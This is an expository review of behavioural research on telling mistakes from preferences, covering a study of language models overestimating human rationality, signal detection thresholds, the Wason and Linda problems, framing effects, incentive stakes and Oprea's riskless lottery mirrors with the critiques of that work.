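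Researchers can also measure some limits separately, as they did with the scatter of each person's touches in the pointing experiments. An observer could estimate Alice's k from her choices between sums of money, then use that value to interpret her walk. He could then no longer adjust k to fit the walk, but he would have to assume that she is as impatient about doughnuts as about money. If she isn't, the wrong k could lead him to infer the wrong preference. To estimate the cost of thought, he could vary the time available or the pay for accuracy, and require a single estimate to fit all the results. Payments can also fix the utilities. A poor fit then has to count against either the assumed rule of choice or the assumption that people wanted the money.

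### What language models assume about people

A language model that advises people or acts for them also has to infer what they want from what they do. Nobody programs explicitly how it does this, so researchers have to work it out from the model's answers. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3, on two tasks from psychology.

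In the first task, the models predicted which of two gambles a person would choose. Liu and colleagues compared the predictions with people's recorded choices on 9,831 problems, and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's choices correlated with this rule at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94 and with people's choices at only 0.61. The models that answered immediately were less consistent, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to people's choices.

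In this task, "rational" means only maximising average winnings, so the results show that the models predicted people would do this more than they actually do. Some of the difference may reflect people's preferences, such as caution, rather than their errors. An assistant that relied on these predictions would misjudge its users in either case.

The second task was to infer preferences from choices. Alan Jern and colleagues had shown people 47 choices between bags of sweets and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing that sweet alone over a bag of two others is stronger evidence than choosing it when nothing else is on offer. In another version the items were electric shocks, so choosing one shock over two is only weak evidence of liking it. Jern and colleagues' rational models assume noisy rationality,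 add up the values of the items in each bag and apply Bayes' rule. For sweets, people's rankings correlated at 0.98 with these models.

Liu and colleagues gave the language models the same choices in pairs. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.51. So the models that overestimated how closely people follow average payoffs interpreted people's choices much as people do. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why language models' behaviour can seem human to us even when it differs from ours.

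They ran the second task in April and May 2024, several generations of models ago, and both tasks are abstract. They also did not ask people to predict the gambles, so they could not compare the two sets of predictions directly. But an earlier study they cite, by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than those others are.

People treat a stranger choosing sweets as almost perfectly rational, yet participants in the restaurant experiments readily mentioned temptation. The sweets task doesn't describe the stranger's history, any regret or a walk past a shop window, whereas Alice set out for one place and ended up in another. Perhaps people assume rationality by default and think of a bias only when something in the story suggests one. If so, they will miss biases that leave no such sign, and a language model that interprets choices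 as people do will probably miss them too. Asking people to check the model's inferences would not reveal the error. Evans and colleagues relied on human judges to assess their own program, and named finding an alternative to this standard as a priority for later work.

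## Whether participants adopt the goal the experimenter assigns

When a participant earns less than she could have, the experimenter who set the payments will usually call the shortfall a bias. This is right only if the participant was pursuing the assigned goal and understood the task. A researcher using inverse planning would ask what else the participant might have wanted, and one who relies on reflective preferences would ask whether she stands by what she did. Vernon Smith's conditions for induced value describe what the payments must do, but not what a particular participant is trying to achieve.

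### Two explanations of one threshold

A signal detection experiment illustrates the difficulty. On each trial, a participant looks at a noisy image and says whether it contains a target. Half of the images do. The evidence for a target varies from image to image, but is on average one standard deviation stronger when the target is there (a *sensitivity* of 1). The participant earns 1 point for correctly reporting a target (a hit), 3 points for correctly reporting that there is none (a correct rejection) and nothing for an error.

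Her best strategy depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence she sees if there is a target, divided by its probability if there is none. Since half the images contain a target, saying "target" earns her on average an amount proportional to 1 times the ratio, and saying "no target" an amount proportional to 3. She should therefore report a target only when the ratio is above 3. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives the general formula for average reward, which adds up the points for each outcome, weighted by how often it occurs. If H is her rate of hits and F her rate of false alarms, the formula here becomes

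average points per trial = ½ × H + ½ × 3 × (1 − F).

A threshold of 3 maximises what the experimenter asked the participant to maximise, while a threshold of 1 maximises how often the participant is right. Suppose the experimenter finds that the participant uses 1.65.

| Threshold | Correct answers in 100 trials | Points in 100 trials | Points plus 2.1 for each correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 138 | 283 |
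| 1.65 | 67 | 151 | 292 |
| 3 | 61 | 155 | 284 |

One explanation is that she is too cautious. She has moved from the neutral threshold of 1 towards the one that earns the most points, but not far enough, and so loses about 4 points in every 100 trials. Another explanation, shown in the last column of the table, is that she privately values each correct answer at v points, on top of what the experimenter pays. Her best threshold is then (3 + v)/(1 + v), so her actual threshold of 1.65 is optimal if v is about 2.1.

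If a point is worth a tenth of a cent, a private value of 2.1 points means she would give up about a fifth of a cent to be right. That is not an unusual preference, even though 2.1 points is more than twice the 1 point that a hit earns.

### Evidence that people care about being right

An experimenter can distinguish between these explanations by using a task with the same best threshold but no conflict between points and accuracy. Suppose only a quarter of the images contain a target, and every correct answer earns 1 point. The best threshold is again 3, but it also gives the most correct answers, so a participant who likes being right has no reason to use a different one.

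*Toward a unified theory of decision criterion learning in perceptual categorization* (Maddox, 2002) reviews studies in which people's thresholds were nearly optimal when one category was more common than the other, but clearly suboptimal when the payoffs differed, even if the best threshold was identical. Maddox and Corey Bohil had proposed in 1998 that people try to maximise accuracy as well as reward, and settle on a threshold between the most accurate one and the most rewarding one.

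They tested this by changing the feedback. Participants diagnosed imaginary patients from the height of a bar, and one diagnosis was worth three times as much as the other. After each answer, the usual display showed what the correct answer would have earned. Nobody can be right every time in this task, but this display makes every error look like a failure. An alternative display showed what the best strategy had earned on that trial, which was sometimes nothing. With this display, participants' thresholds moved closer to the best one, especially in the harder version of the task, where maximising points means giving up the most accuracy. On a scale where 0 means caring only about reward and 1 only about accuracy, the estimated weight on accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.46. When the two diseases differed in frequency instead of value, the alternative display made no difference, as Maddox and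 Bohil's proposal predicts.

This is good evidence that accuracy competes with reward, but it doesn't show whether participants valued accuracy for itself. They may have misunderstood what counted as doing well until the new display showed them that a good player of this game gets some answers wrong.

Bohil and Maddox also multiplied all the points by six, which should reduce the influence of a fixed private value on being right. In the worked example, it would raise the best threshold for someone with a private value of 2.1 points from 1.65 to about 2.5. Averaged over all conditions, participants' thresholds were 0.58 standard deviations short of the best one with the original points, and 0.51 short with six times as many. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that a fixed private value would have to be about 4.7 points to explain the first gap, and that the second gap would then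 be only about 0.25. So either people valued a correct answer more when it carried more points, or some of the shortfall was not a preference.

Maddox and his colleagues think some of it comes from difficulty in learning. Near the best threshold, moving the threshold hardly changes the reward (155 points against 151 in the table above), so participants learn little from practice about where to set it. Their model fits the results only when it includes both this difficulty and a concern for accuracy.

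The same competition appears when participants can earn more by answering faster. *Of monkeys and men* cites two studies in which some participants answered more slowly and accurately than would have earned them the most per minute, at least while they were new to the task. If a concern for accuracy fades with practice, it is more likely to be an initial guess about what the experimenter wants than a lasting preference. Participants in many experiments have to guess, because they are told to be "as fast and accurate as possible" but not how much accuracy to give up to save a second. *Time-varying decision boundaries* points out that a model of optimal choice can't predict behaviour in these tasks, because nobody knows what the participants are optimising.

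### What participants take the question to be

Even a participant who wants to do what the experimenter asks has to interpret the request. Psychologists call this interpretation her *task construal*, and two of the best-known demonstrations of human irrationality depend on it.

The original version of Peter Wason's card puzzle uses letters and numbers instead of mushrooms and rashes. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The logical answer is E and 7, the only cards that could reveal a violation. Usually no more than about one person in ten chooses those two, and most choose E alone or E and 4.

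Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater's reinterpretation is that people choose the cards they expect to learn most from. In their precise 1994 version of this idea, participants compare two hypotheses, that the rule holds and that the number is unrelated to the letter. If the hypotheses start out equally likely, the participant has one bit of uncertainty. A card's value is how much she expects turning it over to reduce that uncertainty.

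The table shows the results for two cases. In the first, a tenth of cards have a vowel, and a tenth of the cards without a vowel have an even number. In the second, both proportions are a half.

| Card | Expected information if both are rare | Expected information if both are common |
|---|---|---|
| E (vowel) | 0.76 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 4 (even) | 0.16 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 7 (odd) | 0.05 bits | 0.31 bits |
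| K (consonant) | 0 bits | 0 bits |

If both properties in the rule are rare, ranking the cards by how informative they are matches how often people choose them. If both are common, the logical answer is also the most informative one. This is a problem for the proposal because even numbers aren't rare; half of all whole numbers are even. Oaksford and Chater reply that people bring an assumption of rarity from everyday life, where most if-then statements concern uncommon things. That is plausible, but it means that participants have adopted a sensible goal, learning about the world, and pursued it with assumptions that don't fit the cards.

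When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, and the task is to catch people who may be breaking it, about three quarters of participants correctly check the beer drinker and the person who is under age. So most people can look for violations when that is plainly the task. But they may also find a familiar rule easier to reason about, and comparing this version with the abstract ones doesn't separate the two explanations. Students who gave the logical answer to Stanovich and West's abstract versions had higher SAT scores on average, but they may only have been better at guessing which question the experimenter had in mind.

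The Linda problem, where most people rate "bank teller" as less likely than "bank teller and a feminist", raises a similar doubt. Their answer is wrong only if "bank teller" includes bank tellers who are feminists. In conversation, people expect a speaker to mention whatever matters, so someone who reads the two statements side by side may take the first to mean that Linda is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. If a participant thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Linda is a bank teller, and that four in five bank tellers like her are feminists, then the chance is 4 percent that Linda is a feminist bank teller and 1 percent that she is a bank teller but not a feminist. On that reading, the popular answer is correct.

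Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who devised the problem, tested the conversational explanation by changing the first statement to say that Linda is a bank teller whether or not she is a feminist. Fewer people made the error, but more than half still did. More than half also made it when asked which statement they would rather bet on. The explanation therefore accounts for some of the errors but leaves many unexplained.

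Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer add that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible" and "fitting the story". People make far fewer errors when experimenters ask how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers. This wording removes the ambiguity, but it also makes it easier to see that one group contains the other, so the improvement doesn't establish that those who erred on the original question had simply misread it.

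### Two descriptions that carry different information

Experimenters also test rationality by describing the same option in two ways. People judge a medical treatment more favourably if they hear that 80 percent of patients survive than if they hear that 20 percent die. Since the two statements are logically equivalent, researchers usually treat the difference in judgement as an error. Shlomi Sher, Craig McKenzie and their colleagues object that equivalent statements can give a listener different information, because speakers do not choose their words at random. Speakers are more likely to mention a death rate when it is higher than usual, and to use the positive description for things they approve of. A listener who knows this has some reason to think better of a treatment described by its survival rate.

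In a related experiment, participants proposed salaries for two job applicants. One had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar computer language, and the other had written 70 but had lower grades. Participants who saw both applicants offered the one with 70 programs the higher salary. When separate groups saw one applicant each, the one with 10 programs received the higher offer. This apparent inconsistency may reflect the groups' different beliefs about typical applicants. When asked how many programs a typical applicant writes, people who had seen only the applicant with 10 gave much lower numbers than people who had seen only the applicant with 70.

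Sher and McKenzie tested whether these beliefs could explain the salaries by giving each participant's estimates to a new participant as background information. The new participants always evaluated a single applicant, yet the salaries they chose reproduced the original reversal. A similar experiment reproduced the effect of describing a basketball player by shots made instead of shots missed.

These experiments show that reasonable inferences are enough to produce the effects. They don't show that every framing effect works this way. Someone who knows the experimenter chose the wording by tossing a coin should learn nothing from it. But an experimenter who assumes two groups had the same information needs to check what each group believed.

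### What an experiment has to tell people

If participants can reasonably differ about the goal, the question or the facts, an experimenter has to settle all three before calling an answer biased. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, require that a rational person who perfectly perceived everything the experiment showed her could work out the best response. Otherwise, the experiment cannot show that a participant's response was biased.

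For her to work it out, the experiment has to specify:

- the possible *states* of the world, such as whether a flight will be delayed;
- the *actions* the participant can take, such as booking the flight or not;
- a *scoring rule* that gives the value of each action in each state;
- the *signal* she sees, such as a forecast, and enough about how signals relate to states for her to calculate the probability of each state.

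One of their examples is a study in which people use an AI system's predictions to decide whether to book flights. A participant earns 50 cents for booking a flight that is on time and loses a dollar for booking one that is delayed. If she doesn't book, she loses 50 cents when the flight is on time and gains 80 cents when it is delayed. If p is the probability of a delay, booking earns 0.5 − 1.5p on average and not booking earns −0.5 + 1.3p, so she should book only if p is below about 36 percent.

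Suppose the experimenter doesn't tell her these amounts. She might reasonably treat the two mistakes as equally bad and book whenever the chance of a delay is below 50 percent. If she books a flight with a 40 percent chance of delay, the experimenter will score this as a bad decision and may conclude that she trusts the AI system too much, even though she chose correctly for the goal she had reasonably assumed.

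She also needs the right probability. Hullman and colleagues describe a version in which participants see a prediction along with "the model's confidence in its prediction". The number is the model's chance of being right about flights with these features, and doesn't take into account which answer the model gave. If the model is more reliable when it predicts a delay than when it predicts none, she can't calculate the chance of a delay from this number alone. She also couldn't tell from the phrase which kind of confidence was meant.

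They then checked how often researchers meet the requirement, using 46 published studies of people making decisions with AI assistance. In 39 of these, the task had answers that could be scored, and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, and another 3 did so in some conditions (10 in total, or 26 percent). Four of the others reported too little detail to judge. Only 7 of the 39 used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to evaluate them, and 14 paid a flat rate for all answers.

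All the studies came from computing conferences between 2018 and 2021, so 26 percent is not an estimate for psychology or economics, where experimenters more often pay by performance. A study that fails the requirement can still be useful. If researchers randomly assign some people to use an AI system and these people get more answers right, the researchers can conclude that the system caused the improvement, but not that the people without it were reasoning badly.

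An experimenter who meets the requirement can divide a participant's shortfall into parts by cause. The participant may start with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, fail to combine the two properly, or choose the wrong action given what she believes. Hullman and colleagues add that she may have misunderstood the instructions, however complete they were, so every test for a bias still relies on an auxiliary hypothesis of the kind Smith described.

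In her blog post *In the real world people have goals and beliefs*, Jessica Hullman argues that experimenters should state a goal even if doing so doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Without one, participants will make up their own goals, which will differ from person to person. Their answers may look the same as those of people pursuing the stated goal, but the experimenter has no basis for calling those answers good or bad.

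A commenter on the post, who studies how people judge probabilities, objected that this assumes participants are rational and respond to incentives, although much of the research is about whether people are rational. He also saw a danger of circularity, because if experimenters exclude everyone who seems to ignore the assigned goal, only those who behave as expected will remain. This objection is serious for any study that uses performance to decide who understood the task. Experimenters can avoid the circularity by testing understanding separately, for example by asking what reward a given action would earn in a given state, and excluding only people who fail that test.

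His other objection was that some useful experiments have no goal to assign. He had asked people for the probability that Britain would leave the European Union, that Greece would, that both would and that at least one would, to see whether their answers were consistent. Consistency could be defined without any payment. This seems right, and it means the requirement does not apply to every experiment. An inconsistency can show that something has gone wrong without showing which answer is mistaken or what the person wanted.

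A complete description can also make a task pointless. In another example from Hullman and colleagues, participants see election forecasts and decide whether to vote for an assigned candidate. They earn money if the candidate wins a simulated election, but their votes don't affect the result. If voting had a small cost and participants understood the simulation, none should vote. The experimenter, who wanted to learn how forecasts affect turnout, would instead be measuring how many people were confused. Real voters may vote because they feel they ought to, and a payment cannot easily supply that motive.

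### Raising the stakes

Experimental economists have often responded to doubts about participants' motivation by paying them more. If participants neglect the assigned goal because it is worth too little to them, larger payments should bring them closer to the best response.

Some evidence supports this. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, describes Vernon Smith and James Walker's review of 31 studies, in which higher rewards tended to bring behaviour closer to theoretical predictions and make it less variable. In Camerer and Hogarth's review, pay most often left average performance unchanged, though answers tended to vary less. Ralph Hertwig and Andreas Ortmann examined 186 studies in a leading journal of decision research and found that only ten systematically compared paid and unpaid participants. Five of the ten found no significant overall effect of pay.

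Most of these studies used small sums, so they left open whether biases would disappear if the stakes were high enough. Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested this with 1,236 college students in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer more than a month's income for good answers. Other students received ordinary laboratory payments or none. The tasks covered four well-known errors: neglect of base rates, anchoring, failure on Wason's card puzzle, and giving the intuitive but wrong answer to short arithmetic problems. Students facing the highest stakes took about 40 percent longer to answer, so they were evidently trying harder. But their performance improved only slightly or not at all, and the high stakes did not come close to removing the error on any of the tasks.

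For these tasks, this rules out the simplest forms of two explanations. Laziness can't explain much of the error if people who work considerably harder still make it. A small fixed preference, such as a liking for numbers one has just heard, can't explain much of it either, because few people would give up a chance of a month's income to satisfy it. In the signal detection example, for someone with a private value of 2.1 points, multiplying all the points by 100 would move the best threshold from 1.65 to 2.96.

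The experiment provides much less evidence about how participants construed the task. When the prize goes up, a student who thinks the card puzzle is about picking the most informative cards will work harder on the wrong question, but she has no reason to change her answer. The same is true of a student who understands the question but lacks the method to answer it, as many do with base rates. The arithmetic problems leave little room for a different reading, so errors on them are better evidence of faulty reasoning than errors on the card puzzle.

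Higher pay can also change what participants want, which is one of Gneezy's main criticisms of induced values. The theory treats payment as a new motive that outweighs the existing ones, but Gneezy argues that it interacts with them. He and Aldo Rustichini found that people paid a small amount for answering IQ questions did worse than people paid nothing, perhaps because the payment turned a challenge into a poorly paid job. He and several colleagues also found that very large rewards could impair memory, creativity and motor skill. An experimenter who varied only the payment could mistake the first effect for indifference to the goal and the second for a limit on ability.

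Some motives also persist when participants are paid, because they concern the payment itself. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum with another, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse unfair offers. Someone who turns down $1 out of $10 has made a mistake if her goal is to earn money, but not if she would give up a dollar to punish unfairness.

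Gneezy prints replies from two experimental economists, James Cox and Daniel Friedman. Cox maintains that a theory that fails in the laboratory with induced values has failed, whatever happens elsewhere. Friedman says that experimental economists do not believe that people care only about money, and that their experiments are the reason few economists still do. Both replies are fair, but they only defend using payments to test theories. If a theory assumes that people pursue money, refusals in the ultimatum game count against it whether the cause is spite or confusion. But the cause matters a great deal when judging whether a particular person made a mistake.

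Gneezy also warns that complicated payment schemes can confuse people and produce worse data than a simple unpaid question. This conflicts with the demand for a fully specified scoring rule, since an accurate description of it may be hard to follow. Hullman and her colleagues accept that participants sometimes struggle with scoring rules, but think researchers should find better ways to explain them.

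### A design that would separate the explanations

A bias that persists at high stakes could therefore come from a mistake in reasoning, a different understanding of the task, or a preference that grows with the stakes. Paying participants even more will not show which explanation is right. An experimenter would have to vary several features of the same task, choosing changes that should affect behaviour differently under each explanation.

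In the signal detection example, the experimenter could first state the payoffs and the frequency of targets, then check that the participant can say what each answer would earn. He could multiply all the points by 100. He could also give every correct answer the same value and make targets rarer, so that the best threshold is still 3. Finally, he could tell her that the best threshold would give about 155 points and 61 correct answers in 100 trials, compared with 151 points and 67 correct answers for her own, and then offer to apply the best threshold for her.

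| Why she uses 1.65 | All points × 100 | Targets rarer, equal points | Offer of the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| She places a fixed value on being right | Moves close to 3 | Uses 3 | Declines at low stakes, accepts at high stakes |
| She thinks the experimenter is also judging her accuracy | Little change | Uses 3 | Accepts once he explains the scoring |
| She is not trying hard | Moves towards 3 | Falls short of 3 | Accepts |
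| She tries but cannot find the best threshold | Little change | Falls short of 3 | Accepts |

With a private value of 2.1 points, she should start accepting the offer once the points are worth about three times their original value. If she declines it at every level of pay, knowing what she gives up, she may value being right more as the stakes rise. The experimenter would have little reason left to call her choice a bias, because she knew the loss and had no threshold to work out, though a determined sceptic could still say that she is making the same mistake about the offer as about the images.

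## Telling a mistake from a preference

In many of the choices that economists most want to explain, nobody assigns the person a goal. Suppose a woman turns down a coin flip that would win her $15 or lose her $10, and so would earn her $2.50 on average. Her refusal fits two explanations. She may mind losing money more than she enjoys winning it, which economists call *loss aversion*, and in that case she is right to refuse. Or she may have glanced at the offer, noticed the possible loss and undervalued the bet.

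Economists disagree about which explanation is usually right, and have a similar disagreement about impatience. The answer matters to anyone who acts for someone else. When the doctor removed the extra weight on losses from her unconscious patient's survey answers, she overruled a preference if the patient really minded losses that much.

One way to tell whether a choice reflects a mistake or a preference is to give people a closely similar choice with a known right answer. If they get it right, a preference becomes a more likely explanation of the original choice. If the same pattern appears in both choices, people can evidently produce it by mistake.

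### Selling a card worth two dollars

Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak introduced a procedure in 1964 for finding out what an object is worth to its owner. She names the lowest price she would accept, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the object for the amount offered. Otherwise she keeps it.

Suppose she owns a card that she can exchange for $2, and the offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $6. If she names $4 and the offer is $3, she keeps a card worth $2 when she could have had $3. If she names $1 and the offer is $1.50, she sells for $1.50 what she could have exchanged for $2. For offers outside these gaps, she does as well as if she had named $2. A wrong price can therefore lose her money but never gain her any, whatever offer she expects and however she feels about risk. On average,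 naming a price s earns her

2 × s/6 + (36 − s²)/12,

where the first term comes from keeping the card and the second from selling it. The total is highest when s = 2.

Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, tested the procedure with a card of this kind. Because the card had an induced value of $2, they knew what each person should ask for it. A reply to their work, *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect*, reports that only 17 percent of participants named a price within 5 cents of $2, and only 31 percent did after feedback and repetition. The errors were also systematic. People tended to ask too much, and the highest offer they might receive influenced how much they asked.

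Cason and Plott's explanation is that many participants misunderstood the rules and thought they would receive the price they named, as in an ordinary sale. Someone who believes this is solving a different problem, in which a higher price brings in more money if she sells but makes a sale less likely.

| Price named | Actual average earnings | Average earnings if she received her own price |
|---|---|---|
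| $1 | $3.25 | $1.17 |
| $2 | $3.33 | $2.00 |
| $3 | $3.25 | $2.50 |
| $4 | $3.00 | $2.67 |
| $5 | $2.58 | $2.50 |

Under the rules as she understands them, her best price is halfway between the card's value and the highest possible offer. That is $4 here, and it would be $5 if offers went up to $8. So this one misunderstanding would lead people both to ask too much and to ask for more when the range of offers is wider.

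Suppose the object had been a mug, and nobody knew what it was worth to each owner. A researcher would have seen people demand more for the same mug when the offers went up to $8 than when they went up to $6. According to theories of framing, the way an experimenter presents a choice can change what people want. Such a theory would say that people used the highest offer as a reference point, and that a higher reference point made the mug more valuable to them. Cason and Plott argue that mistakes can look like unusual preferences in this way. The researcher can rule out that interpretation for the card, because nobody thinks the range of offers changes what a $2 card is worth.

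The results do not show that this misunderstanding caused every error. A participant who didn't bother to think and named a price near the middle of the range would also ask too much and be influenced by the highest offer. The table shows that naming $3 would cost her only 8 cents on average.

Cason and Plott suggested that misunderstanding might also explain the *endowment effect*, the tendency to demand more for an object one owns than one would pay to get it, which the students with coffee mugs showed. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* reports a test of this, using a version of the procedure in which people answer yes or no to a list of prices. Participants who correctly priced an object of known cash value and could calculate what their choices would earn still showed a robust endowment effect, so misunderstanding the procedure is unlikely to be the whole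 explanation. But they may have made some other mistake, such as asking for more out of a habit of bargaining. Pricing the cash-value object correctly doesn't rule this out, because people have much less reason to bargain over a sum of money than over a mug.

### Lotteries with the risk removed

The card experiment uses the same procedure as the mug experiment but a different object. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, kept the description of the object the same and changed only how it pays. He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money. In one, 90 boxes hold $25 and the other 10 are empty. If a participant owns the lottery, the computer opens one box at random and she receives what is in it. If she owns what Oprea calls the lottery's *deterministic mirror*, the computer opens all 100 boxes and she receives the total divided by 100, which is $22.50 for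 certain. If she sells the mirror for less than that, she gives up money, whatever her attitude to risk.

Participants valued the boxes by choosing repeatedly between them and a sure amount that rose in steps of a dollar. The point at which someone switched to the sure amount showed roughly what the boxes were worth to her. Most of the lotteries came from research on the *fourfold pattern*, in which people seem to take too much notice of small chances and too little of large ones:

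| Boxes that hold the gain or loss | Average gain or loss | Usual value of a $25 gain | Usual value of a $25 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | $2.50 | More than $2.50 | As bad as losing more than $2.50 |
| 90 in 100 | $22.50 | Less than $22.50 | As bad as losing less than $22.50 |

Prospect theory attributes this pattern to uneven weights on probabilities. Many economists have interpreted the weights as part of people's attitude to risk, though others have long regarded them as errors of judgement.

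The main experiment had 184 online participants. Each valued 12 lotteries and the 12 corresponding mirrors, with the order of the two sets chosen at random. Participants received $6, and one in five also received the result of one of their choices. The fourfold pattern appeared in the lotteries, as usual, and also in the mirrors. Oprea measured its strength by adding up the errors in the direction of the pattern. On average, it was 97 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. For each of the 12 tasks, the median difference between a person's valuations of the lottery and its mirror was zero.

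He also looked at loss aversion. Participants chose between nothing and a lottery with equal chances of losing $10 and winning an amount that varied. Someone who refuses until the prize reaches $15 acts as if losses count 1.5 times as much as gains, and the estimates for lotteries ran from 1.5 to nearly 2. In the corresponding mirror, 50 boxes hold $15 and 50 hold a loss of $10, so it pays their average, $2.50, for certain. A participant who turns it down gives up $2.50 and avoids no loss. Many did so anyway, and apparent loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

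People who showed the combined pattern strongly in mirrors also tended to show it strongly in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea classified 59 percent of participants as showing it in mirrors and no more strongly in lotteries, and only 14 percent as showing it in lotteries alone. He concludes that the pattern is largely a response to complexity, meaning the effort of working out what something with many parts is worth. He calls it a "mistake" when people fail to choose what they prefer, even if taking a short cut is sensible given the effort it saves, much as in the resource-rational account of anchoring.

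A shortcut can produce the fourfold pattern. Suppose someone roughly estimates what the boxes are worth and then, to be safe, moves her estimate a fifth of the way towards $12.50, the middle of the range. She will value the mirror with 10 full boxes at $4.50 instead of $2.50, and the one with 90 full boxes at $20.50 instead of $22.50. The mirrors involve no probabilities, so she can't have misjudged any.

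In a further experiment, Oprea gave 90 people mirrors and lotteries with 4 boxes instead of 100, which makes the arithmetic easy, but the results hardly changed. He suggests that people guess to avoid the work of setting the problem up properly. People who decided quickly, gave different answers to the same question or doubted their own choices showed the pattern more strongly in both mirrors and lotteries.

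Another 100 people named their prices under the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure. Changing the procedure moved valuations about four times as far as removing the risk did, and in almost the same way for lotteries and mirrors. Finally, 113 students received more training and five times the expected pay for their choices. Their fourfold pattern was weaker in both kinds of task, and it was 82 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Their loss aversion was only 54 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. It had increased in the lotteries but not in the mirrors, and Oprea acknowledges that this difference may be a sign of a real aversion to loss.

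### Whether participants understood the mirrors

A participant who is given a mirror but thinks the computer will open one box is valuing a lottery. Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* that this confusion was widespread. Before each half of the online experiment, participants answered four questions about how they would be paid. Across all of Oprea's samples, 75 percent of people got at least one wrong.

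These participants' valuations were also erratic. They often valued a plainly worse option above a better one, such as 10 boxes of $25 above 25 boxes of $25. According to Banki and colleagues, they did this five to ten times as often as participants in earlier studies. The 25 percent who made no mistakes in the questions mostly valued mirrors correctly, but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Students, people with technical degrees, people with higher pay and those who did well on a short reasoning test also showed this pattern more in lotteries than in mirrors.

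Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to teach the rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before going on, and they made far fewer errors on the later questions. Making no errors is also a demanding standard, since someone with a 95 percent chance of getting each question right has about a one in three chance of missing at least one of eight.

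His main argument is statistical. Banki and colleagues dropped the 75 percent and reported the median instead of the mean. Among the remaining 25 percent, the median error in mirrors is zero or close to it, but the mean error still follows the fourfold pattern and loss aversion in every task, with high statistical significance. The median hides that errors in mirrors are about three times as likely to follow the pattern as to go against it. He repeats the argument in two short replies to Data Colada blog posts, *Reply to Data Colada 124* and *Reply to Data Colada 125*.

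Both descriptions of the data can be true. Suppose that 75 people correctly value a mirror at $2.50 and 25 others pick any amount between $0 and $25 at random. The median valuation is $2.50, but the mean is $5.00, because nine out of ten random answers are too high. For the mirror with 25 full boxes, worth $6.25, three out of four random answers are too high. So a minority clicking at random can produce errors as lopsided as those Oprea reports, even when nobody is following any strategy, at least in the fourfold tasks.

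Oprea accepts that fairly random choices can produce the pattern, but says mirrors should detect this sort of behaviour. If people value mirrors carelessly, they probably value lotteries carelessly too, so their valuations of lotteries reveal little about their attitude to risk. This is a good reply to the objection that people were careless, but not to the objection that they were confused. If someone mistakes a mirror for a lottery and values it carefully, her valuation may reflect her real attitude to risk, even though she has applied it to the wrong object.

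The erratic answers suggest that carelessness was at least part of the problem, because someone whose only error was thinking that the computer would open one box would have no reason to prefer 10 full boxes to 25. This supports Oprea's argument by casting doubt on the same people's answers about lotteries. But it limits his conclusion, since the fourfold pattern also appeared in earlier studies, where participants made that error much less often.

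The correlation between mirrors and lotteries raises the same difficulty. If some people are careless throughout and others are careful throughout, the careless ones will make larger errors in both tasks. The errors will then be correlated across people, even if the careful ones value lotteries exactly as they wish. Oprea found a similarly strong correlation among people who answered all the opening questions correctly. In July 2025, after Oprea's reply, Wu announced a revised version of the criticism, which also attributes the correlation to noise (*Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, 2025). People who answered the opening questions correctly may still have differed in how much care they took over the next 28 valuations, and that could explain the correlation among them.

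The critics also propose subtracting each person's errors in mirrors from her departures in lotteries, to better estimate her real attitude to risk. Oprea replies that little of the pattern is left after the subtraction, even for the people who seem most sophisticated, and that anyone who subtracts accepts his view that the same errors occur in both tasks. His reply is fair if the mirror errors came from carelessness, but if they came from confusion, subtracting them removes the preference the critics want to measure.

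Oprea's experiments show that people can produce the fourfold pattern and apparent loss aversion even where neither a dislike of risk nor a dislike of loss could justify them. A researcher who finds these patterns in average valuations therefore needs some other reason to call them preferences. It is much less certain that the patterns are about equally strong with and without risk, because that result depends on who takes part and on whether one looks at the mean or the median. The evidence that attentive people are mistaken when they value a lottery below its average payout is weaker still. Part of the loss aversion pattern may well be a preference, since better training and higher pay widened the gap between lotteries and their riskless mirrors.

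### Impatience without delay

Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Oprea have applied the same method to impatience. Economists usually infer impatience from choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. These choices often suggest hyperbolic discounting, which is steepest over the first short delay. Enke and his colleagues gave people versions of these choices with no delay, so impatience could not affect the answers. They also measured how sure people were of their choices and made some of the problems more complex. Oprea summarises the work as showing that hyperbolic discounting is mainly a result of complexity, which makes people respond too little to differences that should matter.

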